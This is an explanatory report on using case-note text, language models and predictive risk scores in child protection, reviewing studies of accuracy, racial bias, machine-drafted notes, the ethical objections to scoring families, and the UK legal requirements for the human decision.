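A risk model needs numbers, and the simplest way to get them from a note is to count words. If the note on the seven-year-old reads "bruise on arm, mother's new partner moved in last month", the software records one "bruise", one "partner" and so on, and ignores word order. "No bruise on arm" gives the same count for "bruise".

Common words dominate raw word counts, so developers often use a method called TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, it multiplies a word's count in a note by ln(N/n), where N is the number of notes and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 notes, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of ln(1), or zero, and a word that appears in ten has a weight of ln(100), or about 4.6.

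A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One group might contain "rent", "landlord" and "eviction", and another "court", "attorney" and "consent". The software then describes each note as a mixture, perhaps 60% of the first group, 30% of the second and 10% of others, and the risk model uses those percentages. A person still has to read examples and decide what each group is about.

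A large language model processes words in order, so it can distinguish "no bruise" from "bruise" and link the partner to the recent move. Developers can use it to turn a note into a list of numbers for another model, or they can ask it a question in plain language. In *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), for example, researchers gave a language model a case note and one goal from the family's service plan, and asked whether the note documented progress towards that goal. They ran the model locally to keep the notes private. A language model's answer is harder to trace to particular words than a word count is.

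### Words and decisions in an English council

Tupper and colleagues studied the words in text written by social workers at one council. Every extra 100 words in a note was associated with a 10% rise in the chance of further action. Each "protective" word was associated with a 3.1% rise, but this association disappeared once the analysis accounted for note length. The same adjustment reduced the rise associated with each "harm" word from 2.2% to 1.0%.

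The length of a case note, like its word choice, may reflect a judgement the worker had already made. A model fitted to such notes could predict the decision quite well from how much the worker typed.

The word "groomed" was linked to further action, but "grooming" was linked to no further action. Tupper and colleagues found that workers tended to write "groomed" when somebody alleged that a person was grooming the child, and "grooming" when they mentioned training materials or a weak allegation against the child. "Love" was linked to further action because workers used it in sentences such as "X does love her children, but…". A word count cannot capture these differences in usage, though a language model might.

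Estimates for rare words are unreliable. The abbreviation "SDM", for a structured decision-making form, apparently lowered the chance of further action by 154 percentage points, although no probability can fall by more than 100. Tupper and colleagues found many weak signals and thought it might not be possible to build a predictive tool with this kind of data.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* (2017) describes a machine-learning model that used topics from case notes, along with details of the child and the referral, to predict which closed cases would escalate. One English council had closed 5,117 children's cases with no further action, and 583 of them later came back and escalated, for instance to a child protection enquiry. The model flagged about 6% of the closed cases, or about 300. Roughly nine in ten of the flagged cases did escalate, and they made up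 nearly half of all those that escalated.

These results are far better than those of the later What Works pilots, in which adding text sometimes made predictions worse and only about four in ten flags were right. The earlier model covered one council over two years, so it may have suited that council's way of writing. Siblings could also have inflated the result, as they did in Allegheny's first published accuracy figures. Social workers often write nearly the same note for each child in a family, so a model trained on one child's note will do well on a sibling's.

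The most useful topic came from notes in which the social worker spent time justifying the closure. One worker said in an interview that staff sometimes have a gut feeling that "this will come back" but lack the evidence to go to court. The model may have detected the worker's own doubts. The team planned a tool that would highlight the revealing sentences and rate the risk red, amber or green. Social workers and managers thought it might be most useful for justifying more time on a case they would otherwise have had to close.

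### Adding notes to a screening score

Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, tested the use of case notes at the screening stage. They had 3.1 million notes from an unnamed American county that gives call screeners a risk score like Allegheny's. They rebuilt the county's model with and without 1,000 words from notes staff had written about the child in the previous year. These notes came from earlier referrals and cases, so even this model would have no information about the mother's new partner.

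Only 29% of the 14,417 test records had any such notes, and the table covers just the children who had them. Across the whole test set, the AUC rose very little, from 0.758 to 0.763.

| Children with notes | Records only | Records and notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Later removed, but not flagged | 41% | 30% |
| Not removed, but flagged | 32% | 40% |
| Gap between Black and white children in the row above | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |

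Among children with case notes, the model that read the notes missed fewer children and raised more false alarms, because having notes raised a child's score whether or not the child later entered care. The flag always covered the top quarter of all children, so flagging more families with notes must have meant flagging fewer without them. Overall, the share of removed children whom the flag missed fell only from 44.0% to 43.6%.

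Field and colleagues found little evidence that the notes worsened racial bias, and across the whole test set the gap between the shares of Black and white children flagged did narrow slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 points. Among children with notes, however, the gap in false alarms more than doubled, as the last row shows. The model also became better at identifying Black children who later entered care than white children who did. Such a change would expose families with a recent file, whom agencies already watch most closely, to repeat investigations.

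### An accuracy of 86.4% from a model that recognised one family

Higher accuracy can also be an illusion. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) studied 277 families discharged by an agency in the American Midwest whose family preservation team helps parents get their children back. They tried to predict whether each child went home, using risk forms, case notes or both.

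One form asks parents to rate their own attitudes to parenting, and the other asks caseworkers to rate how the family is functioning. A topic model reduced each family's case notes to 19 percentages. More than 80% of the cases ended with the child going home, so the team used software to generate artificial examples of the rarer outcome until the models had equal numbers of both outcomes to learn from. They then tested the models on the 30% of families they had held back.

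The best form-based model used the parents' questionnaire, which was available for only 145 families. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Parents' questionnaire | Case notes |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the test | 44 | 84 |
| Children who did not go home | 6 | 14 |
| Of these, recognised by the model | 1 (16.7%) | 5 (35.7%) |
| Overall accuracy | 86.4% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy if it had predicted "home" every time | 86.4% | 83.3% |

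The questionnaire model was right about 38 of 44 families, the same number as another model in the study that predicted every child would go home. A model can score high on accuracy by predicting the common outcome, as in the invented example of 1,000 children, where a rule that flagged nobody was right about 980. Its errors are then concentrated among the few families for whom a warning would matter most.

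The notes-based model was less accurate overall but identified more of the children who did not go home. Moon and colleagues treat this as a sign that notes contain signals that forms lack, but the evidence is thin. The model predicted "not home" for 21 of the 84 families and was right about five. Choosing 21 families at random would catch at least five of the 14 about one time in four. The two models were also tested on different families, and the numbers are too small to establish much, with five out of 14 identified from notes and one out of six from forms. Adding the notes to the forms did not help, since the combined models identified almost none of the children who did not go home.

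The result also has limited relevance to triage. The caseworkers had known these families for some time, and they wrote the notes partly as evidence for the court's decision about reunification. A call worker has a few minutes, perhaps an old file, and a different question to answer. Moon and colleagues conclude that notes are unsuitable for predicting case outcomes, but 277 families and 19 topic percentages are not enough to support that claim. Their data do show that a large amount of text doesn't necessarily make a model better.

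### What notes record that scores leave out

Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, used similar notes for a different purpose, to learn what caseworkers write about that a risk score does not contain. They analysed 12,391 entries about 462 families with a topic model that researchers can guide towards subjects they know to be important by supplying a few starting words, such as "rent" or "attorney".

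Many entries described problems outside the parents' control. In one, parents were missing supervised visits with their son because they were looking for stable housing, which they saw as the bigger goal. The caseworker wanted documents explaining the absences. A structured record might contain only the missed visits. In another entry, a parent reported rodents in the home. The caseworker pressed the landlord to act, but also completed a safety assessment that put the infestation permanently on the family's file.

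The notes also showed that risks and strengths rose and fell throughout the case among families who had more than 40 contacts with the agency. A parent might finish a parenting course in the same month they lose a job. A score calculated on one date cannot reflect these changes, and a model that counts old problems without recording which have been solved will tend to overestimate the family's risk.

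Saxena and colleagues advise against feeding case notes into predictive models. They chose to study the family preservation team's notes because that team met parents regularly. Notes by the investigators who first assessed a family contained more impressions, and sometimes contradictory facts. Triage staff would mostly have investigators' notes. Caseworkers also differ in what they include. One described children's moods on the drive to a visit, while another recorded only the travel arrangements. Inexperienced caseworkers may leave out their own mistakes, and parents have little say over what goes in.

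Human readers also have to work with gaps in case notes, so the gaps alone are not a reason to keep notes away from software. But a colleague who knows that a certain worker writes three lines about everybody can allow for that or ring and ask, while a model might take the short note as a sign that little was wrong.

### ChatGPT against 581 social workers

A general-purpose language model needs no training on a council's own files. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, gave ChatGPT 12 anonymised referrals that one English council received in 2020. They told it to act as an experienced child protection social worker and to answer each question with a number from 0 to 100. The questions covered how the council would respond, what plan the child would be on within 12 weeks, and points specific to the case, such as whether police would arrest the father.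 In an earlier study, 581 social workers made 21,193 judgements about the same referrals.

Wilkins and Benett compared the forecasts using the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the results. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a worker gives an assessment a 60% chance and any other response 40%:

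- If an assessment follows, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32.
- If something else happens, it is (0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72.

ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, where lower scores are better. Individual workers ranged from 0.22 to 1.55. An even guess between two outcomes scores 0.50, so neither average looks impressive, although some questions had four options, for which an even guess would score 0.75. Nobody told the participants that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 100%, so a worker who gave 80% to each of two such outcomes scored badly even if they understood the family well.

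#### Why winning on 11 of 12 was not significant

By Wilkins and Benett's count, ChatGPT scored better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, though the published scores for one of those 11 are the same to two decimal places. The difference between the overall averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

The test compared the sizes of the scores, which varied a great deal between referrals. ChatGPT's advantage ranged from almost nothing to 0.25, but it did clearly worse on one referral, from the police about possible sexual exploitation, where it scored 0.66 against the workers' 0.48 (higher is worse). With so few referrals, an average advantage of 0.07 could be due to chance.

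The test may also have been too cautious. It treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, although both came from the same referrals, some of which were harder than others. Comparing the published scores referral by referral gives a p-value of about 0.05, and counting only which side scored higher on each referral gives about 0.01. ChatGPT was probably better than the average participant on these 12 referrals. It is much less certain that it would be better on other councils' referrals.

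Several features of the comparison also favoured ChatGPT. The benchmark was the average score of individuals working alone. If the researchers had averaged the 581 forecasts before scoring them, the result could not have been worse than 0.49 and would probably have been better. A triage team that talks a case through is closer to that averaged forecast than to a lone worker. The social workers were volunteers answering a survey and could not ring the school. Many questions were also about what the council would do, such as whether it would hold a strategy meeting, and someone who forecasts that well does not necessarily judge well whether the child is safe.

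#### Newer models

The test used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old, so the result is very weak evidence of how well a current model would do. There seems to be no published repeat with a 2026 model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives language models a different task, building a risk model from 30,000 invented referral records that contain no notes, and examines the code and explanations they produce.

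A repeat of Wilkins and Benett's study would need referrals that have never appeared online, more than one council, and several answers to each question, since a language model can give a different number each time and they asked ChatGPT only once. It would also need some outcomes that the council does not decide, such as later injuries, because otherwise the model could score well by imitating the council.

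### Summaries and drafted notes

Agencies have shown more interest in software that organises notes than in software that predicts from them, according to Field and colleagues. Organising notes seems safer because a person still makes the decision, but that person depends on the notes. If a summary leaves out the mother's new partner, or a drafted note records a bruise on the wrong child, the mistake becomes part of the evidence for the decision.

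In Allegheny, staff corrected many faulty scores because they could still see the family's true history on another screen. When software writes the record, a later reader has nothing else to compare it with. A risk model fitted to the same notes would repeat any mistake in them, and its agreement with the file would look like confirmation.

Field and colleagues tested how often tools that pick out people's names miss them. A caseworker might use such a tool to search a long file for relatives who could take in a child at short notice. The researchers checked whether the tools found the names of clients known to appear in the notes. In notes on open cases, one widely used tool found 73% of white clients' first names and 61% of Black clients'. The best tool found 98% and 96%.

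The best tool missed 3.8% of Black clients' names and 2.0% of white clients' names. The tools tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words. If the software misses an aunt's name, the child could spend the night with strangers instead of with her. Newer language models probably find more names, but an agency would have to check whether they also close the gap between Black and white clients.

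The same study tested software that works out which words in a note refer to the same person or problem. After training on the county's notes, the software found a slightly larger share of the problems in notes about Black families and a slightly larger share of the services and supports in notes about white families. The test covered only 80 notes, and the differences were not statistically significant. A summary with the same pattern would make Black families look worse, even if every statement in it were true.

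Extracted information also loses its context. Field and colleagues think a worker who reads the notes may find it easier to tell reliable statements from unreliable ones than a worker who sees only what the software picks out.

#### Notes that software writes

A model that drafts a note from a conversation or from jottings may also invent details. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) examines this risk in a related field, at a children's rehabilitation centre called KidsAbility. Developers there adapted a small language model to turn occupational therapists' brief jottings into formal records. They trained it on thousands of old formal notes paired with artificial jottings generated by software. Ten therapists then assessed the adapted model and Microsoft's Copilot. The paper concludes that language models still struggle to write clinical notes.

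The training method could teach the model to add details that nobody wrote down, for example if the artificial jottings say "worked on grip" and the matching formal note says "worked on grip with scissors for ten minutes". Fluent, plausible inventions are hard to spot, particularly for a therapist or social worker who has seen five families that day.

When a tool such as Magic Notes drafts the record, omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. A social worker who was in the room may notice a wrong statement when reading the draft, but if the draft leaves out a teacher's remark about a parent's new partner, the worker has to remember it unprompted. Supervisors and later triage staff were not there, so they have no memory of the remark to check the draft against.

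Saxena and colleagues found that notes written by people have omissions too, so a fair test would compare machine-drafted notes with ordinary ones. An agency could record a sample of conversations with consent, have some staff write notes by hand and others edit a machine draft, and ask experienced practitioners to list what each version left out or got wrong. Measuring the time saved would not reveal these omissions and errors. Keeping the transcript would let a later reader check a disputed sentence, but the agency would then be storing everything a family said in their own home.

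Families would struggle to catch these errors. Field and colleagues point out that parents probably have some idea of what the structured records contain, such as a criminal conviction, but typically do not know what caseworkers have written about them and have no way to contest it.

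## The ethical case against letting scores allocate support

Many practitioners and ethicists distrust risk scores, partly because parents who cannot read their own case notes cannot challenge a score either. Most of their other objections would hold even if the records were accurate and the model predicted well. The objections are stronger against letting a score decide which families get support than against showing it to a worker who then decides.

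### The 2020 ethics review

In January 2020, eight months before it reported that its pilot models had failed, What Works for Children's Social Care published *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020). It had commissioned the review from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Oxford's Rees Centre, which studies social care and education. What Works asked them whether using machine learning in children's social care is ethical and, if so, how and in what circumstances.

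Leslie and colleagues surveyed the literature and compared eight ethical codes for social workers with 11 statements of principles for AI. In July 2019 they held a discussion with 31 people from government, councils, universities, charities and companies. In December the Family Rights Group helped them run a workshop with ten family members who had experience of children's social care. The family members also revised the draft recommendations. Ten people cannot speak for all families, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

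The comparison produced four values: respect for each person's dignity, sincere connection between people, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protection of social justice. Few people would reject any of these, so they settle little by themselves. The conditions that Leslie and colleagues attach to the use of a model are more demanding:

- The model must not weaken the relationship between workers and families for the sake of administrative efficiency.
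- The council's staff, culture and resources must be ready for it.
- The data must be representative, relevant, recent and accurate.
- Workers must be able to understand why a family got its score, which rules out opaque models for decisions about individual families.
- Staff must learn how often the model goes wrong and in what ways, and must answer for how they use it.
- Affected families must have a say from the design stage onwards.

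A council has to meet all of these, so a good model used by untrained staff would not be enough. Leslie and colleagues concluded that the state of the system presented "significant challenges" to scoring individual families responsibly. They were more open to analysis of organisations, citing a model that helped Ofsted, the English inspectorate, choose which fostering agencies to inspect first.

Their eight recommendations start with mandatory national standards. They want families to take part, by consent, whenever a council designs or buys a model, and they want councils to share what they learn. They ask for research on whether services are ready for such tools, how councils already use data, and the root causes of families' need. They also recommend models that aim at good outcomes and take account of a family's strengths, and better staff training in recording and reading data. The Department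 for Education's non-statutory guidance of 2024 only partly meets the call for national standards.

### A family judged by other families

A mother's score is roughly how often the predicted event happened in past families with records like hers. The objection is that the state needs a reason specific to her family before it interferes, and what happened to other families is not such a reason. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on workshops with American parents and workers, in which one parent objected to the inference that living in a certain neighbourhood "must mean I'm a shitty parent".

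Some of the facts that models use seem especially unfair to rely on. In American research, a parent's own childhood in foster care helps predict maltreatment of that parent's children. Leslie and colleagues test such a fact with four questions borrowed from criminal justice research: whether the person chose it, whether officials can record it reliably, whether using it invades the person's privacy, and whether it helps cause the outcome. A childhood in care is easy to record, but nobody chooses it, it is private, and its causal role is disputed.

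The best reply to the objection that scores judge a family by what happened to others is that workers do this too. A call worker who worries about a mother because of three earlier referrals is relying on what happened to other mothers with that history. The score makes the generalisation explicit and applies it to everyone in the same way. This reply is good when a score prompts somebody to visit, because the visit provides reasons specific to that family, but poor when the score alone determines who gets a place, because nobody then looks for such reasons.

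### Whose lives are in the records

People at the 2019 discussion complained that councils hold too little data on "the rich". Poorer families have longer records, partly because police often patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily, while a child in danger in a wealthy home may have none. Police records also omit some reported crimes. A 2014 audit, which Leslie and colleagues cite, found that UK police had failed to record 19% of the reports they should have recorded. The head of a private child welfare agency told Stapleton and colleagues that if a family has six past cases, there were six times when "we weren't helpful to a family".

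Better modelling cannot remove this problem. Signs of poverty and discrimination predict the recorded outcomes, so a model becomes accurate partly by reproducing those patterns. If a council then offers extra help to a high-scoring family, the extra contact may be added to the family's record and raise its next score.

The most developed reply is Dare and Gambrill's *Ethical Analysis* (2017), which Allegheny County commissioned before it launched its tool. It compares the tool with predictive policing. If police stop young Black men more often than others, they find more offences among them, and a model fitted to those records will recommend more stops, which add to the records without helping anyone. Dare and Gambrill argue that a hotline score instead leads to a visit to find out how much danger a child is really in and to offer help. If biased records have inflated the score, the visit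 can correct the error.

The strength of this reply depends on what a visit is like. One parent said officials undressed her child and searched her cupboards. Another said she rang a domestic violence hotline for help, and that the agency investigated her and took her child. For these parents, the comparison with policing fits quite well. The reply works better for voluntary support, since longer records would bring poor families more offers of help. But children missing from the databases would get no offer.

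Dare and Gambrill also quote an early finding by the tool's developers. When Allegheny screeners had to arrange a home visit before deciding, they were more inclined to close referrals about Black children. When they could decide without one, they were more inclined to investigate Black children than white children. Knowing more about the family may therefore narrow the racial gap. Yet when the county launched the score, it made these early visits compulsory for fewer children, while encouraging staff to order more at their discretion.

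### Help that comes with a score

If contact with public services can raise a family's score, parents have a reason to avoid them. A parent in the workshops said communities "hide in their struggles" rather than ask for support, and a worker said families with the most contact with public systems "are the ones who get reported on constantly". A former social worker told Leslie and colleagues that needless investigations, and cases left open too long because of a high score, could also discourage families from asking for help.

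As Allegheny County points out, its screeners could already open every record the tool uses. But a cautious parent has more to fear from a model that counts a record of addiction treatment every time than from a screener who may overlook it.

There is little direct evidence on whether scores deter families from seeking help. The Colorado trial found little sign that scores kept families away from hospital, but families in both groups lived in the same county, so comparing the groups would not have revealed any fear that affected them all.

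Stigma is a separate problem, because even an offer that a family welcomes can carry it. Speaking of parents who need welfare after a partner leaves, a mother in the workshops said, "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." An administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need". Others disliked any label from a predictive model.

Dare and Gambrill accept that scores can stigmatise, and propose two safeguards. Only trained staff who need the score should see it, and their training should stress that a high-scoring parent has not done anything yet. Allegheny adopted both. But restricting access also keeps parents from seeing their own scores, and neighbours can still see the visits. Offering support to every family in an area would avoid singling anyone out, but would spread the help more thinly.

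Allegheny has since developed a second model to help allocate support through Hello Baby, a programme for families with young babies. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, examined whether singling out families was proportionate and considered "function creep", the spread of a tool to purposes its makers did not plan, inside or beyond the county. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) explains how the county used his advice and that of a second reviewer. Function creep matters a great deal to parents because a score used to offer a parenting class this year could prompt an investigation next year. Workshop participants wanted strict rules against such reuse.

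### Who answers for the decision, and what workers may lose

Nobody can discipline a model or call it to give evidence. Leslie and colleagues describe an "accountability gap" when software takes over work that accountable people used to do. After a bad decision, the worker can blame the score, the manager can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the council's data. Workers in the American study instead feared that they would be blamed whenever they disagreed with the score. One imagined people responding to a child's death with "this tool told you".

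Defenders reply that a named person still decides. In its answer to Dare and Gambrill, Allegheny County said that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement. Dare and Gambrill add that a model leaves a record, so researchers can measure how it treats Black and white families, which is much harder to do with hunches. Both points are fair, but a supervisor who follows the county's policy may have to go against the software's high-risk default. The law also addresses how real the human decision must be.

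A related worry is that workers who rely on a score will stop developing their own judgement. Automation bias is most likely when a tool is usually right and its user has several other tasks, conditions that are common on a busy hotline. A 2007–08 Australian study found that practitioners used decision tools to show accountability and consistency within the organisation rather than to help them decide.

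A public servant at the 2019 discussion reported the opposite problem. Social workers had ignored the risk scores in their software, but they valued the software for gathering facts, such as a child's school attendance, that they could discuss with the family. Ignoring the scores does not reduce workers' skill, but it means the council gains nothing from the predictions.

Allegheny's newer screeners caught wrongly low scores about as well as senior screeners did. This counts against the deskilling argument, though the newer screeners had learned the job alongside the senior ones. Leslie and colleagues recommend using examples of the model's failures in staff training, and displaying each score with the reasons for it and its uncertainty.

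### High risk is not the same as benefit from help

The most important objection to allocating support by score is that a risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, but a manager with too few places needs to know how much each place would change that likelihood. This objection applies even if the scores are unbiased. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative family | Risk without support | Risk with support | Reduction |
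|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| B | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

Suppose a council has 100 families like A, 100 like B, and 100 support places. It should expect 42 bad outcomes if nobody gets support, 40 if the places go to the families like A, who score highest, and 34 if they go to the families like B. Preventing one bad outcome takes 50 places among the families like A, and 12 or 13 among the families like B.

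The risks in the table are already exactly right, so better prediction would not help. In the notation used earlier, a perfect score would give E[Y⁰ | X], the risk if the family gets no support. The benefit of support is E[Y⁰ | X] − E[Y¹ | X], where Y¹ is the outcome with support, and the score does not estimate the second term.

Supporters of scores can answer that a family's risk limits how much it can benefit, since support cannot lower a 1% risk by more than one percentage point. A score could therefore rule out families with very little to gain. If support cut every family's risk by the same proportion, ranking families by risk would also rank them correctly by benefit. A cut of one third, for example, would lower A's risk by ten points and B's by four.

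The disagreement is therefore about whether help is proportionally as effective for families in the deepest trouble as for others. A weekly parenting class may do little for a parent with a severe addiction but a lot for one who is exhausted. An intensive service might do the reverse. Managers can find out by allocating scarce places by lottery and comparing the results at different levels of risk, but they would first have to record what help each family received. Leslie and colleagues describe a project with 19 English councils that found particularly little of this data.

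Some people would still choose family A, because a child at 30% risk has a stronger claim than a child at 12%, even if help achieves less. That view is defensible, but a council that holds it should say so openly. Otherwise the council makes the decision unnoticed when it chooses its software. Benefit also depends on things a worker learns by asking, such as whether the mother of the bruised seven-year-old wants help with her new partner.

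Dare and Gambrill make a related point using the World Health Organization's principles for medical screening, which include having a treatment for the condition. They ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nobody treats it effectively. Allegheny County answered that its score prompts an investigation, and that only then can staff identify the families who most need a service. This is a reasonable defence of a hotline tool, but it also implies that the score is unsuitable for choosing who gets the service.

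### The defence from present practice

Dare and Gambrill approved of the Allegheny tool. They point out that screeners were already deciding every day which families to investigate, with incomplete information and familiar biases, such as seeking facts that fit a first impression, and would still have to do so without the tool. If the tool predicts better, they argue, staff will wrongly suspect fewer families and miss fewer children, reducing both stigma and danger. They conclude that it would be ethically troubling *not* to use the most accurate tool.

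Unaided judgement is indeed flawed. The English councils that Tupper and colleagues studied took fewer referrals further when they arrived at a weekend. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, one screener there might have counted a father's recent criminal record against a family while a colleague ignored a similar record in another. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (Chouldechova and colleagues, 2018) describes human judgements as themselves "biased and imperfect". Even Leslie and colleagues, who are much more sceptical, cite research in which social workers gave too much weight to vivid details and were slow to change their minds, as well as American studies in which statistical risk assessments sometimes predicted better than individual workers.

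The argument is weak in its use of "most accurate", which here means most accurate at predicting removal. It also compares the score only with the old way of working, not with extra staff or more home visits.

Dare and Gambrill's approval is also conditional. They require trained staff, continuous monitoring, effective services and enough money, and say the county must not use the tool as a chance to cut child protection. A council that bought a score to cope with a shrinking budget could not rely on their argument. Their analysis also covers only whom to investigate after a call, not who should get a place on a support programme. Within those limits, the two randomised trials give their argument some support, since staff in both kept the final decision.

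The county called the reviewers "an independent team of ethicists", which overstates their distance from the project. Both were among the researchers whose joint proposal won the contract to build the tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of documents about it. This doesn't weaken the argument, but approval from an outsider would count for more.

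### What parents and workers proposed instead

Stapleton and colleagues asked people affected by the system whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They ran seven online workshops, independently of any agency, with 35 participants. Fourteen were parents who had been investigated by an agency or otherwise affected by the system, and 20 had worked or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Each session began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion and 20 minutes for participants to write down ideas for changing the models or the system.

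Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child protective services to make unbiased decisions, and one did. These figures do not represent general opinion, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Very few had been in foster care as children, so the study provides little evidence of the views of the people the system exists to protect. Even so, many workers agreed with the parents.

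They had a long list of alternatives:

- Use the data to evaluate the agency, its workers, foster homes and services, instead of the parents.
- Give teachers and others who must by law report concerns a tool that suggests when *not* to report, and where else a family could find help.
- Hire and train staff better, reduce caseloads, and let teams make decisions.
- Change the laws on compulsory reporting.
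- Give money directly to families.
- Replace the models with checklists and structured ways of working, or abolish the system and start again.

Some participants also wanted to keep predictive models but use them to decide who gets services first, not whom to investigate. The risk-and-benefit argument counts against this use. Others in the workshops opposed it because they expected any service linked to the agency to bring more surveillance.

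The alternatives to scores also have problems. Workers said that colleagues often manipulate checklists to get the answer they want, and one admitted to doing so "all the time" to turn a ten-day response into an immediate one. Allegheny paid the developers of its model more than $1 million. Divided among a year's referrals, at 80 a day, that is about $35 each, which would not change many families' lives. Smaller caseloads look more promising, because a worker with more time can find out things that are missing from both the notes and the score, but they cost far more than software.

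Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the models. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that many affected people see an investigation as a punishment and would distrust a score however accurate it was. An agency cannot fix that distrust by explaining the model better. Several participants saw some use for the tools. One, who licensed services for a public agency, thought the tools could reduce individual workers' bias "in the meantime", while larger reforms took shape.

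### New Zealand and Oregon

Ethical objections stopped a plan in New Zealand. Officials at the Ministry of Social Development wanted to give a risk score to all 60,000 children born in one year, then observe them for two years to see whether the predictions came true. According to Newstalk ZB's *Tolley puts a stop to child abuse study*, nobody would have acted on the risks during that time. The minister, Anne Tolley, wrote on the official papers that children are not "lab rats". In July 2015, RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* reported that she had refused to let the study go ahead, and that the Children's Commissioner doubted an ethics committee would ever have approved it.

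Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by the Algorithm*, a teaching case for public servants, trace the proposal to a 2014 briefing and note that the minister read it in a way the ministry had not intended. She was not the only one to object. The ministry had asked two academics for opposing opinions to send to an ethics committee, and one of them, the statistician Nevil Pierse, wrote that the whole study should stop (McLean, *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*). According to the Ministry of Social Development's web page *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, which lists the project's papers, the ministry planned to delete its copy of the study data by December 2015.

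The study's designers faced a dilemma. If staff help the children with high scores, the help may prevent the predicted harm and make the prediction look wrong. If staff do nothing, they watch children they believe are in danger. Testing the model on children born earlier, whose histories are already known, avoids much of this difficulty, but it does not answer the deeper objection that the state would have scored newborn babies about whom nobody had raised a concern. Allegheny's developers also considered scoring children at birth, but decided to score them only after somebody called the hotline.

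Since 2018, hotline workers in Oregon had used a tool inspired by Allegheny's. Its developers used only child welfare records and added a "fairness correction" to reduce racial bias. On 19 May 2022, the Department of Human Services told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in who is investigated (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) confirms the email and the date.

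The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation of Allegheny's tool, and an Oregon senator had asked the department about racial bias. But a spokesman said the department had long been considering a change, and he would not say which disparities had influenced the change. Objections were therefore probably only part of the reason.

Oregon also published no clear evidence that its tool had widened or narrowed any gap, and such evidence would have been hard to get. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* (2019), the state introduced the tool while it was merging its hotlines, changing its screening practice and hiring many new staff from outside child welfare. The department warned that it might be difficult to isolate the effect of any one change.

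Oregon replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a kind of questionnaire. A predictive model outperformed this kind of questionnaire in the California comparison, and some of Stapleton's participants said workers manipulate it. Oregon's families still face a standardised risk assessment, but the worker can now read every question that goes into it.

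## What the law requires of the human decision

Agencies that use risk scores usually reassure critics that a member of staff makes the final decision. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, data protection law includes a test of whether that is true. American federal law has no such general test, but it limits how an agency may treat disabled people and racial minorities, whether or not the agency uses a score.

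The seven-year-old with the bruised arm scores 4 because the family has had little contact with the council, so the software proposes closing the referral. The supervisor has a dozen more referrals waiting and can spend two minutes on this one. They look at the score and the family's short record, then click "accept" without opening the teacher's account. The software logs the supervisor's name beside the decision.

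### The council's own duties in England

The Children Act 1989 places the duty to protect children on the council, which cannot hand it to software. The section 47 duty to investigate begins when the council has "reasonable cause to suspect" actual or likely significant harm, a threshold well below proof. The council must also take reasonable steps to see the child, unless it already has enough information.

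The teacher's account alone might meet that threshold. If it does, the council must make enquiries, however long the supervisor spent on the decision. The score does not change this duty, because a model built on family history has no information about the bruise. A council that opened an enquiry only because of a high score, such as 19, would struggle to show that it suspected harm to this particular child.

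Section 17, which covers support for children in need, also requires a council to find out a child's wishes and feelings, as far as is practicable, and consider them before deciding what services to provide. A council that filled support places in order of score would skip that step. English public law also forbids an authority that has discretion from following a rule so rigidly that it stops considering exceptions, so any policy on scores must leave staff free to depart from it.

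A human check also does not satisfy public bodies' duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their work affects different groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Officers reviewed each match before acting on it, but that did not make up for the failure to check the software.

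### Whether the supervisor's involvement was meaningful

Under data protection law, it also matters whether a person took part in the decision at all. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with new Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited most fully automated decisions with serious effects, but the new articles permit many of them if the organisation offers safeguards.

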